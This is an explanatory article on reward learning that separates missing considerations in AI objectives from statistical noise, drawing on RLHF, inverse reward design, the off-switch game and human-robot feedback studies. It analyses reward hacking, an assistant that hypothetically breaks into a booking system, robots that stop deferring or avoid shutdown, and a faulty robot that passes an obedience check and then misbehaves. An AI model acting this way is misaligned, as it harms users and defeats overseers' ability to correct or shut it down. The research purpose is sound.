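# Telling missing considerations from statistical noise in AI alignment methods

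## Noisy objectives and incomplete objectives

AI alignment tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most current methods use an objective, a numerical score that training or planning tries to increase. In chess the right score is easy to specify, with 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) treat chess as the exception. In richer settings nobody can list every situation and assign each a value, so developers either write a simplified score by hand or train a model to produce one from human judgments.

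The target is what the relevant people want from the system, with every consideration included. The proxy is the score used in its place. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. A designer who wants short commutes might reward average speed, because higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving.

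A proxy can miss its target because the developers had too few judgments, or judgments too noisy, to estimate it well. Collecting more judgments fixes this. A proxy can also miss because of a specification gap, which is a consideration that matters to the target but is absent from the proxy, or from every objective the method can represent. More data does not close a specification gap, and because most measures of confidence improve with the amount of data, it may also make the system more confident in a wrong score.

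### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

The best-known learned proxies come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number r. The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice,

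P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

and picks the r that makes the observed choices most probable. Only differences in r enter the formula, so comparisons never fix the absolute level of reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

average reward − τ × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy).

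A policy is a rule for choosing responses, and the reference policy is the trusted model from the first step. The KL divergence measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which is why the optimization needs a restraint. Liu and colleagues recommend the penalty whether the reward model is noisy or misspecified, and nothing in the penalty depends on which error is present. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, but it is the part whose objective is fitted statistically.

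### A reward model with one consideration missing

Suppose every option open to a system has two features, x and z, and its true value is 2x − 3z. The options could be changes to a computer program, with x the speed gained and z the security lost. The reward model has only x as input. In the training data x has mean 0 and variance 1, and z follows it loosely:

z = 0.5x + u,

where u is independent of x and has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Raters judge each option on both features, and their labels carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. (They give scores directly, which keeps the arithmetic short. With comparisons z would be missing from the differences in the same way.)

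Substituting for z gives

label = 2x − 3(0.5x + u) + noise = 0.5x − 3u + noise.

A regression of the labels on x therefore gives a slope of 0.5. The leftover variance is 1.00, with 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 from u and 0.64 from the raters. With n labels, the standard error of the slope is therefore 1/√n, which is 0.1 at 100 labels and 0.01 at 10,000.

This estimate is correct for the options it came from, where the average true value at a given x is 0.5x. Fresh labels scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1, as the fit implies. The proxy and the true value have a correlation of about 0.64. A developer would benefit from using the model to choose among ordinary options, because those with x = 2 have an average true value of 1, compared with 0 for an option picked at random.

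Now an optimizer searches a much wider set of options for a high score and returns one with x = 4 and z = 4. The model, trained on 10,000 labels, predicts a value of 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, with a standard error of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The true value is 8 − 12 = −4.

| Labels | Standard error of slope | Expected prediction at x = 4 | Standard error of prediction | True value | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
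| 100 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −4 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.04 | −4 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.004 | −4 | 1,500 |

The slope of 0.5 combines +2 for x itself with −1.5 for the amount of z that usually comes with it. An ordinary option with x = 4 would have z near 2 and would indeed be worth about 2. But the score gives z no weight of its own, so the search does not keep z near its usual level. The optimizer returned an option with z two units higher than usual, which is ten standard deviations of u. Each extra unit of z lowers the option's value by 3, which accounts for the whole error of 6.

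This fits the definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. Here the training distribution serves as the base policy. Its average true value is 0, and the optimizer ends at −4. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount where the base policy seldom or never goes, so a fairly strong correlation in training does not guarantee that the proxy is accurate there. Laidlaw and colleagues find that the correlation breaks down in the same way in simulated traffic control, pandemic mitigation and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF.

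The size of the flaw is also a poor guide to the damage. Van Roy describes an agent that moves between a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent has to stay in the common state for a very long time. Suppose a proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it gives a reward of M/20. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the best policy under that proxy is to stay at the intermediate state forever, which gives a true average reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

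### What statistical uncertainty covers

Machine learning usually divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the best model, which further information can remove. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with someone guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. That person may give even odds, as with the coin, but can easily resolve the doubt. In the example above, the scatter of labels around the line is aleatoric and the standard error of the slope is epistemic.

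Statistical uncertainty, in the sense needed to tell the two errors apart, is uncertainty about quantities in a stated model that more data of the same kind would reduce. The standard error of the slope is a clear example. More labels do not reduce the scatter of individual labels, but they do give a better estimate of its size and average out its effect on the slope. Usage varies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as another name for aleatoric, while *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) ties the word to sample size and concludes that a "statistical aleatoric" uncertainty makes no sense.

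The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of inputs. In the example, z accounts for 0.36 of the leftover variance of 1.00, but an analyst who has only x will count all of it as noise. Recording z as well reduces the leftover variance to 0.64. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the working rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty but sometimes raise epistemic uncertainty. With 100 labels in the example, adding z to the regression raises the standard error on the coefficient of x from 0.10 to about 0.22, because x and z move together and the regression has to separate their effects.

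Every learning method picks its answer from a hypothesis space, the set of objectives or world models it can choose among. More data brings the answer closer to the best member of that space, but even the best member may still be poor. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming realizability, which means that the truth lies in the hypothesis space. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that doubt about the hypothesis space itself is "simply ignored", and they think that to some extent it has to be, since nobody could infer anything from data without some assumptions.

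Deep networks can approximate almost any function, but this cannot make up for a missing input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the assumption for such networks, with a caveat about the other assumptions in play, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that the field now makes it implicitly. In the example, the best possible predictor of the labels from x is exactly 0.5x, so a network of any size with x as its only input would learn the same line and make the same mistake at the same option. The hypothesis space contains the truth about labels given x but not the target, 2x − 3z. A developer who checks only whether the network is big enough will therefore miss the problem.

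Reward models for language systems read whole responses, and it may seem that such a model could hardly lack an input. Laidlaw's co-author Anca Dragan, in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives several hypothetical ways in which considerations still go missing:

- Raters may not see what happened. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, the assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user sees a reservation and approves.
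- A bad feature may never turn up in training, so that no label penalizes it.
- A feature may be good in small amounts and bad in large ones. If a little persuasion earns approval in training, the reward model can give persuasion a positive weight at every level.

Van Roy adds a case in which the model leaves out something the raters considered. In an early experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, people compared short clips of play. They plausibly favored clips that brought the character nearer to a key because of what would come later, but the model was fitted as if each choice depended only on the rewards within the clips. The trained policy climbed the ladder on the way to the key and stalled at the top.

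Dragan advises that a system keep a full distribution over possible reward functions rather than settle on one. Dragan says this should help with spurious correlations, but if the feedback is systematically biased, the system will still infer the wrong thing. The approach also depends on the distribution including a reward function that contains the missing consideration.

### Knightian uncertainty and four levels of not knowing

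In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Knightian uncertainty now means uncertainty for which there is no good basis for assigning a single probability. Machine-learning papers often equate it with epistemic uncertainty. For instance, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) list "Knightian uncertainty" and "unknown unknowns" among other names for epistemic uncertainty in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. They do so because, they argue, a single probability distribution cannot distinguish ignorance from even odds, and they work with richer representations, such as sets of distributions, that can.

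Readers may combine this usage with the more common one, in which epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part that more data removes. They may then wrongly conclude that more data also removes Knightian uncertainty, and that an epistemic estimate of 0.04 includes some allowance for considerations like z. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the field's inconsistency to having terms for only two concepts when researchers need several.

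Other writers keep Knightian uncertainty separate. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) relays an argument by Lehman and colleagues that the axioms of the Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, exclude it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), a review whose author declares that a language model wrote the prose, puts it in a third category, beyond aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, which covers doubt about whether the model has the right variables and categories. On this view, what lies outside the specification "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear ...". That is a little too strong for the example, where z adds 0.36 to the leftover variance. But this looks like moderate noise, and nothing connects it to the error of 6 at one particular option.

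*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, by the economists Hansen and Sargent, distinguishes kinds of uncertainty more finely. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities, like the noise in one rater's label after someone has measured its spread. Ambiguity means not knowing how to weight several stated probability models, such as one in which z stays at half of x under optimization and another in which z rises as fast as x. Misspecification means that a model's probabilities are flawed in unknown ways, as when a developer suspects that the line fails far from the training data but has no alternative to write down. Unawareness, where nobody has thought of z at all, falls outside these three categories. Decision theorists have formal criteria for ambiguity and misspecification. Formal models of unawareness also exist, including the reinforcement learning model with growing awareness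 in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025).

A specification gap can arise at more than one of these levels. If a team knows security matters but has no way to score it, its proxy will omit security, just as the proxy of a team that never considered security would. But the team that knows about the omission can plan around it.

### Would more data of the same kind shrink this error?

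The practical test is whether more data of the same kind would reduce the error. Data of the same kind means the same recorded features, judged by the same raters under the same instructions, on options from the same source. Collecting more labels would reduce the error in the slope estimated from 100 labels. It would not help with the option where x = 4 and z = 4, because going from 100 labels to a million leaves the error at 6 while making the model's uncertainty a hundred times smaller.

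Here, 100 labels with z recorded would help more than 10,000 labels without it. If the developer fits both features to those 100 labels, the regression gives the optimizer's choice a value of about −4 with a standard error of about 0.9, which is imprecise but enough to reject it. A single label on the optimizer's choice would also expose the problem, since the rater would return something near −4 where the model predicts 2 with a scatter of 1. But someone would have to notice the discrepancy and look for its cause, because adding that label to the other 10,000 would only move the slope from 0.500 to 0.498.

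Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the distinction between more data and different data holds even for uncertainty that a model represents. In Young's construction, all training inputs are at one location, where labels are fair coin flips. The label at a second location equals a hidden bit that is unrelated to the training data. More training data leaves uncertainty about that label at its maximum, but one observation from the second location removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. Calibration checks do not reveal the second part, because the predictions match the observed frequencies.

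Young's case is milder in one respect than the regression on x, because its model includes the hidden bit and an exact calculation gives the full uncertainty about it. The regression has no term for z, so even an exact calculation gives 0.04.

An error that persists as data is added does not by itself prove a specification gap. It may be noise in individual outcomes, which does not shift the average. It may also come from a part of the model that the data never tested, in which case a correct calculation shows wide uncertainty. A specification gap is the more likely explanation when the estimate is confident and evidence from another source contradicts it. Establishing that the error persists also takes some care, because a developer sees only a finite stretch of the learning curve and, as Young points out, an uncertainty that falls slowly looks flat over such a stretch. It is therefore worth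 changing the data as well as adding to it before deciding which error is present.

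## Writing down what the method is uncertain about

Before collecting different data, a developer can write down the method's hypothesis space and check whether it could include the missing consideration. In the earlier example, the hypothesis space for the regression on x consists of the objectives w·x, where w is any number, so none of them includes z. This check matters most for methods that keep a probability distribution over objectives, because their users may read the spread of that distribution as a measure of everything that could be wrong.

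### A probability distribution over objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's preferences from their behavior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple form of it in which a person repeatedly orders a robot, meaning any autonomous system, to take some action. The reward of action a in situation s is θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists the action's features and θ lists their weights. Only the person knows θ. The person is also "noisily rational", ordering action a with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)/β). When β is small, the person nearly always orders the best action, and as β grows, their orders become close to random.

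Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior P(θ) and multiplies it by the probability of each observed order:

P(θ | orders) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(θ·φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)/β) / Σₐ exp(θ·φ(sᵢ, a)/β) ].

A θ with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the orders are, and a feature that is absent from φ has no weight to be uncertain about. A feature that is in φ does have a weight, but the orders carry no information about it if every available action has the same value of that feature. The feature then multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the uncertainty about this one stays as wide as it was in the prior.

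### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer writes a reward with maps of dirt and grass in mind and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava.

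Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It first models the designer. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, M the setting the designer had in mind, and φ̃ the average feature totals of the behavior that w̃ produces in M. The model is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

so designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behavior in the setting they considered. (Here a large β means a reliable designer, the reverse of its meaning above.) Bayes' rule turns this around:

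P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

M contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every possible written reward. The lava weight therefore drops out of the exponential and Z, and its distribution remains the prior. The weights on dirt and grass affect behavior in M, so the update narrows their distributions.

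Uncertainty about w* affects the route only if the planner takes it into account. A planner that maximizes expected reward ignores it, because it uses only the mean of the distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw samples of w* and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across them. In their preliminary comparisons, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a single sample then has to assign a low reward to only one type of terrain. The worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature doesn't change preferences but can change which option has the best worst case. Measuring features relative to their average in the design setting worked best.

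In the main experiment, the design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The outcome measured was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the easier versions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain type, including lava. In the harder versions, it had only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer scored the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those three.

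Inverse reward design avoided lava reliably with the indicators, and the results with raw numbers followed the same pattern. All methods did worse when the designer trained a classifier on the three familiar terrains and defined the reward on its output, because the classifier had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as target. Another version used two sensors that always agreed in the design setting but disagreed on lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The literal robot went to lava cells when they were closer, while inverse reward design tended to send the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed.

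A robot using this method avoids whatever is new, including good things "like a giant pot of gold". The method also needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no reward in their linear hypothesis space would represent the true one well.

### Known, unmentioned and unrepresentable features

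A designer may know that a feature matters but not how much, as with grass. The system may represent a feature that the designer never mentioned, as with lava when it has its own indicator or a distinctive pattern among the 50 numbers. Or the system may have no way to represent a feature at all, which could happen with lava under the color encoding.

In the earlier example, the true value is 2x − 3z, and the optimizer proposes an option with x = 4 and z = 4, which is worth −4. To illustrate the case of the unmentioned feature, suppose z is recorded but was 0 for every training option, and the prior on its weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The data then put the weight on x near 2 but don't change the prior on the weight of z, so the prediction is 8 with a standard deviation of about 3 × 4 = 12.

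| Status of z | Labels | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, varied in training | 100 | −4 | 0.9 | −5.8 |
| Recorded, always 0 in training | 100 | 8 | 12 | −16 |
| Not recorded | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.92 |

A planner that scores each option two standard deviations below its predicted value will choose an ordinary option worth 0 over the bad option whenever z is recorded. When z is missing, it accepts the bad option, and it would have to subtract more than 50 standard deviations to reject it. The prediction for the unmentioned feature has the largest error in the table, 12, but its stated uncertainty is wide enough to include the true value.

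Inverse reward design therefore helps with unknown weights and unmentioned features, but not with features outside the representation. For unmentioned features, the protection comes entirely from the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3, the cautious score would be about 5.5 and the planner would accept the option.

### The off-switch argument

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about the objective will also keep a system open to correction, which would be a defense against errors nobody foresaw. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the standard argument. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, and it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait, in which case the person may switch it off. A rational person blocks the action exactly when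 U is negative, so the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values of U. Suppose the robot gives an 80% chance to U = 10 and a 20% chance to U = −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, while waiting has an expected value of 8, because the person blocks the bad case.

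If the person makes the wrong call 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, still more than the 4 from acting. But if the robot's confidence that the action is good rises to 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so the robot no longer waits. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

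Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add the learning step that the original game leaves out. They set it up as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message about it. The person sends a set of preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate how much better some new option is than the status quo. Write m for that estimate, v for its standard deviation, σ for the noise in the person's judgment of each option, and s = √(v² + 2σ²). Their expression for the expected gain from deferring, relative to the status quo, then simplifies to

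m Φ(m/s) + (v²/s) φ(m/s),

where Φ and φ are here the standard normal distribution function and density. The robot should defer when this is at least as large as both m and 0.

If the person's judgments are free of noise, the condition always holds. If the judgments are noisy and the robot has no uncertainty, it never holds. If the judgments are noisy and the robot is uncertain, whether it holds depends on the balance between v and σ. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that approximated the full distribution sometimes did. If communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty avoids supervision even when the person is perfectly rational.

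A robot must therefore be uncertain to defer to a fallible person, and it must be uncertain about the right thing. Benavoli and colleagues note that their conclusions do not depend on the robot being correct, so a robot that is certain but wrong also fails to defer. The table above gives an example. Let the status quo be worth 0 and let σ, the raters' noise from before, be 0.8. If z is recorded but never varied, m = 8 and v = 12. Deferring is then worth about 9.8 and acting 8, so the robot defers. If z is missing, m = 2 and v = 0.04. Deferring is then worth about 1.92 and acting 2.00, so the robot acts and loses 4, although the person would almost certainly have stopped it if asked.

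### Deference when the model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested this kind of failure in simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it would have with the right model, and people could be better off with a robot that followed every order. Unnecessary features made the robot more obedient, but in the long run it still outperformed a robot that followed every order by as much as a robot with the right model did.

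An order given because of a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. Suppose the available actions have x = 1, 2 and 4, and the person orders x = 2 because it has the lowest z, a feature the robot's model lacks. If rewards can only take the form w·x, a positive w favors 4 and a negative w favors 1, so no value of w makes 2 the best choice. A robot that acts on its best estimate of w will never carry out that order. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to give a robot too many features than too few, and they use unexpected early disobedience as a sign that features are missing. Extra features help only if one of them captures what is missing, which is hard to arrange for a consideration nobody has thought of.

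*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot's reward formula is correct except for an unknown parameter. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values the risky path at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that path whatever it believes about θ and whatever the person orders.

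The faulty robot encounters θ = 1 in 5% of cases and loses 50 each time. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, when the reward is never more than 2. An ordinary shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the instruction, the person can follow a policy with an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the states in which the instruction works, the faulty robot will avoid them, and the expected value becomes negative again.

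Carey's other example is closer to a missing feature. Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own only if its model fits the orders well. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one when acting on its own. The person always orders the good action, and the robot's predictions match the orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that keeps working even when the prior, the reward function or the set of actions is wrong.

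### Fully updated deference

The problem of fully updated deference applies even without programming errors. The robot defers because the person's decision carries information about the objective. A capable robot may be able to get that information in other ways, such as by watching people, and then pursue the objective itself. If it expects to do so better than people could, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their model, and that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

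Making human behavior uninformative does not solve this, since the robot would then have no reason to defer to it. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not solve it either, because once the robot has learned all it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and acts as it would with a fixed objective. One participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but does not find the objection very compelling.

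Defenders of the approach reply that the objection assumes a bad prior. If the prior gives some probability to the true objective, and the evidence can identify it, the robot will learn what people want. If it then resists shutdown, shutdown would in fact be worse by people's own standards. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write such a prior, and that an off switch is supposed to protect people when the prior is wrong.

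Both sides' arguments therefore depend on the hypothesis space. If it contains the target and the data can identify it, the robot's loss of deference is much less worrying. If the target is missing, the robot becomes confident in the best available substitute and has less reason to defer as its evidence grows. This is a serious problem for using uncertainty to protect against a specification gap.

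Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch and inverse reward design papers, has argued that designers should deal with missing features by ensuring realizability and letting the system add previously unknown features as it learns. This addresses the right weakness, but it needs a way to notice that a feature is missing and work out what it is.

### When the data cannot single out the truth

Even if the target is in the hypothesis space, the available data may fit several objectives equally well. This is partial identifiability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a simple form of it, an "inference ceiling", which arises when every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose k actions are best for the true goal and m for the other, and a perfectly rational person picks evenly among the best actions. If the robot starts with probability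 b on the true goal and sees one action that is best for both, its new probability is

(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m).

With b = 0.5, k = 1 and m = 2, this probability is 2/3. If the two goals have the same best actions in every situation the robot observes, the probability stays at b however long it watches.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a similar ambiguity in human feedback. They assume that people value an outcome by its features, weighted by how much they care about each, but give feedback based on the features they believe are present. In an early experiment, evaluators watching video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Even if evaluators' beliefs are known, more than one set of values for the outcomes can fit their feedback. This ambiguity disappears if the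 beliefs they form across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

Suppose evaluators believe that two features are present to the same degree in everything they see. Their feedback then reveals only the sum of the two features' weights. Weights of 1 and 1 fit the feedback as well as weights of 3 and −1, but an outcome with only the second feature is worth 1 under the first pair and −1 under the second. The two sensors in the lava experiment had the same problem, because no reward written for the design setting could show which sensor to trust.

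Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know evaluators' beliefs exactly. A model that "covers" the true one is enough, provided that the ambiguity also disappears in the covering model. A model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. This is again a condition on the hypothesis space, and the developer has to judge whether the model is rich enough to meet it.

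A milder ambiguity is that noise-free preferences alone determine a utility only up to transformations that preserve the order of options, as Benavoli and colleagues remark. This does not affect the ranking of known outcomes, but it can affect the decision whether to defer, because that decision compares expected values.

Under partial identifiability, a full distribution over objectives stays wide in some direction, and a developer can look for options that the remaining candidates score differently. Asking the designer one question about such an option may settle the matter, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions like this to be key to using their method. When no candidate includes the missing feature, the differences between candidates don't show what to ask. A method that reports only a single best objective returns one answer in both cases, so a developer can't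 tell the two cases apart from its output.

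## Looking for missing considerations in feedback data

A missing feature can leave traces in the feedback even when the method's output shows no sign of it. People who care about something the model lacks make choices that the model predicts badly, and these errors tend to be systematic. However, each trace researchers have found can also have other causes, and each can be absent when a feature is missing.

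### Feedback that fits no hypothesis

Most reward learning fixes in advance how reliable people are. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate it from the feedback. In their setting, a person guides a robot arm along a path to show how it should carry a cup. The robot assumes that the path has a cost θ·φ(path), with features such as closeness to a laptop. It also assumes that the person is noisily rational:

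P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·φ(path)) / Σ exp(−β θ·φ(path′)),

where the sum runs over the paths the person could have taken. As in inverse reward design, a large β means a reliable person, and β = 0 means random choices. The robot keeps a joint belief about θ and β and updates it after each demonstration:

b(θ, β | path) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

Doubling θ and halving β doesn't change the predictions, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 to make values of β comparable. They call β the robot's situational confidence. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ, probably none of the hypotheses is right, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

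In the earlier example, a person always picks x = 2 from the options 1, 2 and 4 because it has the lowest z. The robot's possible rewards are w·x, with w = 1 or w = −1. The best-fitting β is 0 under w = 1 and about 0.23 under w = −1, where the model still gives the person's choice a probability of only 35%, compared with 33% for a random pick. β is therefore low under both hypotheses, even though the person is perfectly consistent. Someone choosing at random would make the same choice 20 times in a row less than once in a billion attempts. This consistency, which β alone doesn't capture, points to a missing feature rather than carelessness.

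Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm under different instructions. The robot's model had three features (efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop), 19 possible weightings of those features, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| Instruction | Feature in the model? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 gave high β on the right weights | Right weights, β about 1 |
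| Avoid the person's body | No | Low β on all weights | Still more probability on the lowest β |
| Avoid the body, from another starting point | No | Some gave high β on avoiding the laptop, others low β on all weights | Fairly low β, with laptop avoidance slightly ahead |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right weights, β fairly high |

With the third instruction, the method missed some gaps in the robot's model, because some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. The last instruction nearly caused a false alarm. Under the robot's cost function, the ideal path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so they looked unreliable even though the model had the right feature.

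A user study then tested whether the estimate helps a robot learn from physical corrections. Here β depends on how efficient a push is. Pushing straight down changes the distance from the table efficiently, but pushing mostly sideways does not, which suggests that the person wants something else. Twelve participants corrected the robot on four tasks, two of which involved a feature it lacked. On those two, the robot that estimated β ended with behavior closer to the desired path than a robot that trusted every correction equally (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). On the other two tasks, neither measure differed significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β, but no significant difference in how well it completed or understood the task.

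This is expected because the method limits the damage from a missing feature without learning the feature. When β is low, the robot mostly keeps its old objective. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some applications the robot could discard corrections it can't explain. But such a correction may be the only evidence that a feature is missing, so stopping to ask seems much better when a missed consideration could do serious harm.

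Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot can lack a feature, still explain the input fairly well, and so mistake the missing feature for slight noise. This is especially likely in a rich hypothesis space, where some hypothesis may fit almost any single demonstration. Their remedy is to collect more, and more varied, data until no single hypothesis fits all of it. They also acknowledge that a robot with low confidence can't tell whether it lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose. They tested the method with only a few features, which gives little evidence about how well it would work for a neural reward model.

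### A learner that gets worse with more feedback

A developer can also watch what happens as feedback accumulates. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated 500 people teaching a robot arm. Each person gave different weights to distance from a bowl, height above a table and distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration, then made ten choices between pairs of paths.

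One of the learners was DemPref, an earlier Bayesian method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With all three features, it did better than Mehta and Losey's own method, which trains neural networks without a feature list. With one feature removed (averaged over removing each in turn), DemPref's paths got worse as more preferences came in, and it finished behind the networks. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the learner treating choices about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

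If a Bayesian learner's prior and its model of people are right, more feedback can't lower the expected value of its choices. Bad luck can make single runs worse, but a steady decline in an average over 500 people, as in this curve, means that some assumption is wrong.

The earlier regression on x shows how performance can decline as labels are added. With n labels, a planner that subtracts two standard errors from its estimates scores the option with x = 4 and z = 4 at 2 − 8/√n. Below 16 labels this score is negative, so the penalty for uncertainty happens to keep the planner on an ordinary option worth 0. Once n exceeds 16, the score is positive and the planner takes the option, which is actually worth −4.

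After that switch the curve is flat, so a developer who starts with 10,000 labels will not see the decline without retraining on smaller subsets. The developer also needs a measure of quality that is independent of the scores being tested, because the planner's own score for the bad option keeps rising with n. Mehta and Losey could use the true reward because they had written it. In other cases, the developer might use fresh judgments of the final behavior from people who can see all its effects.

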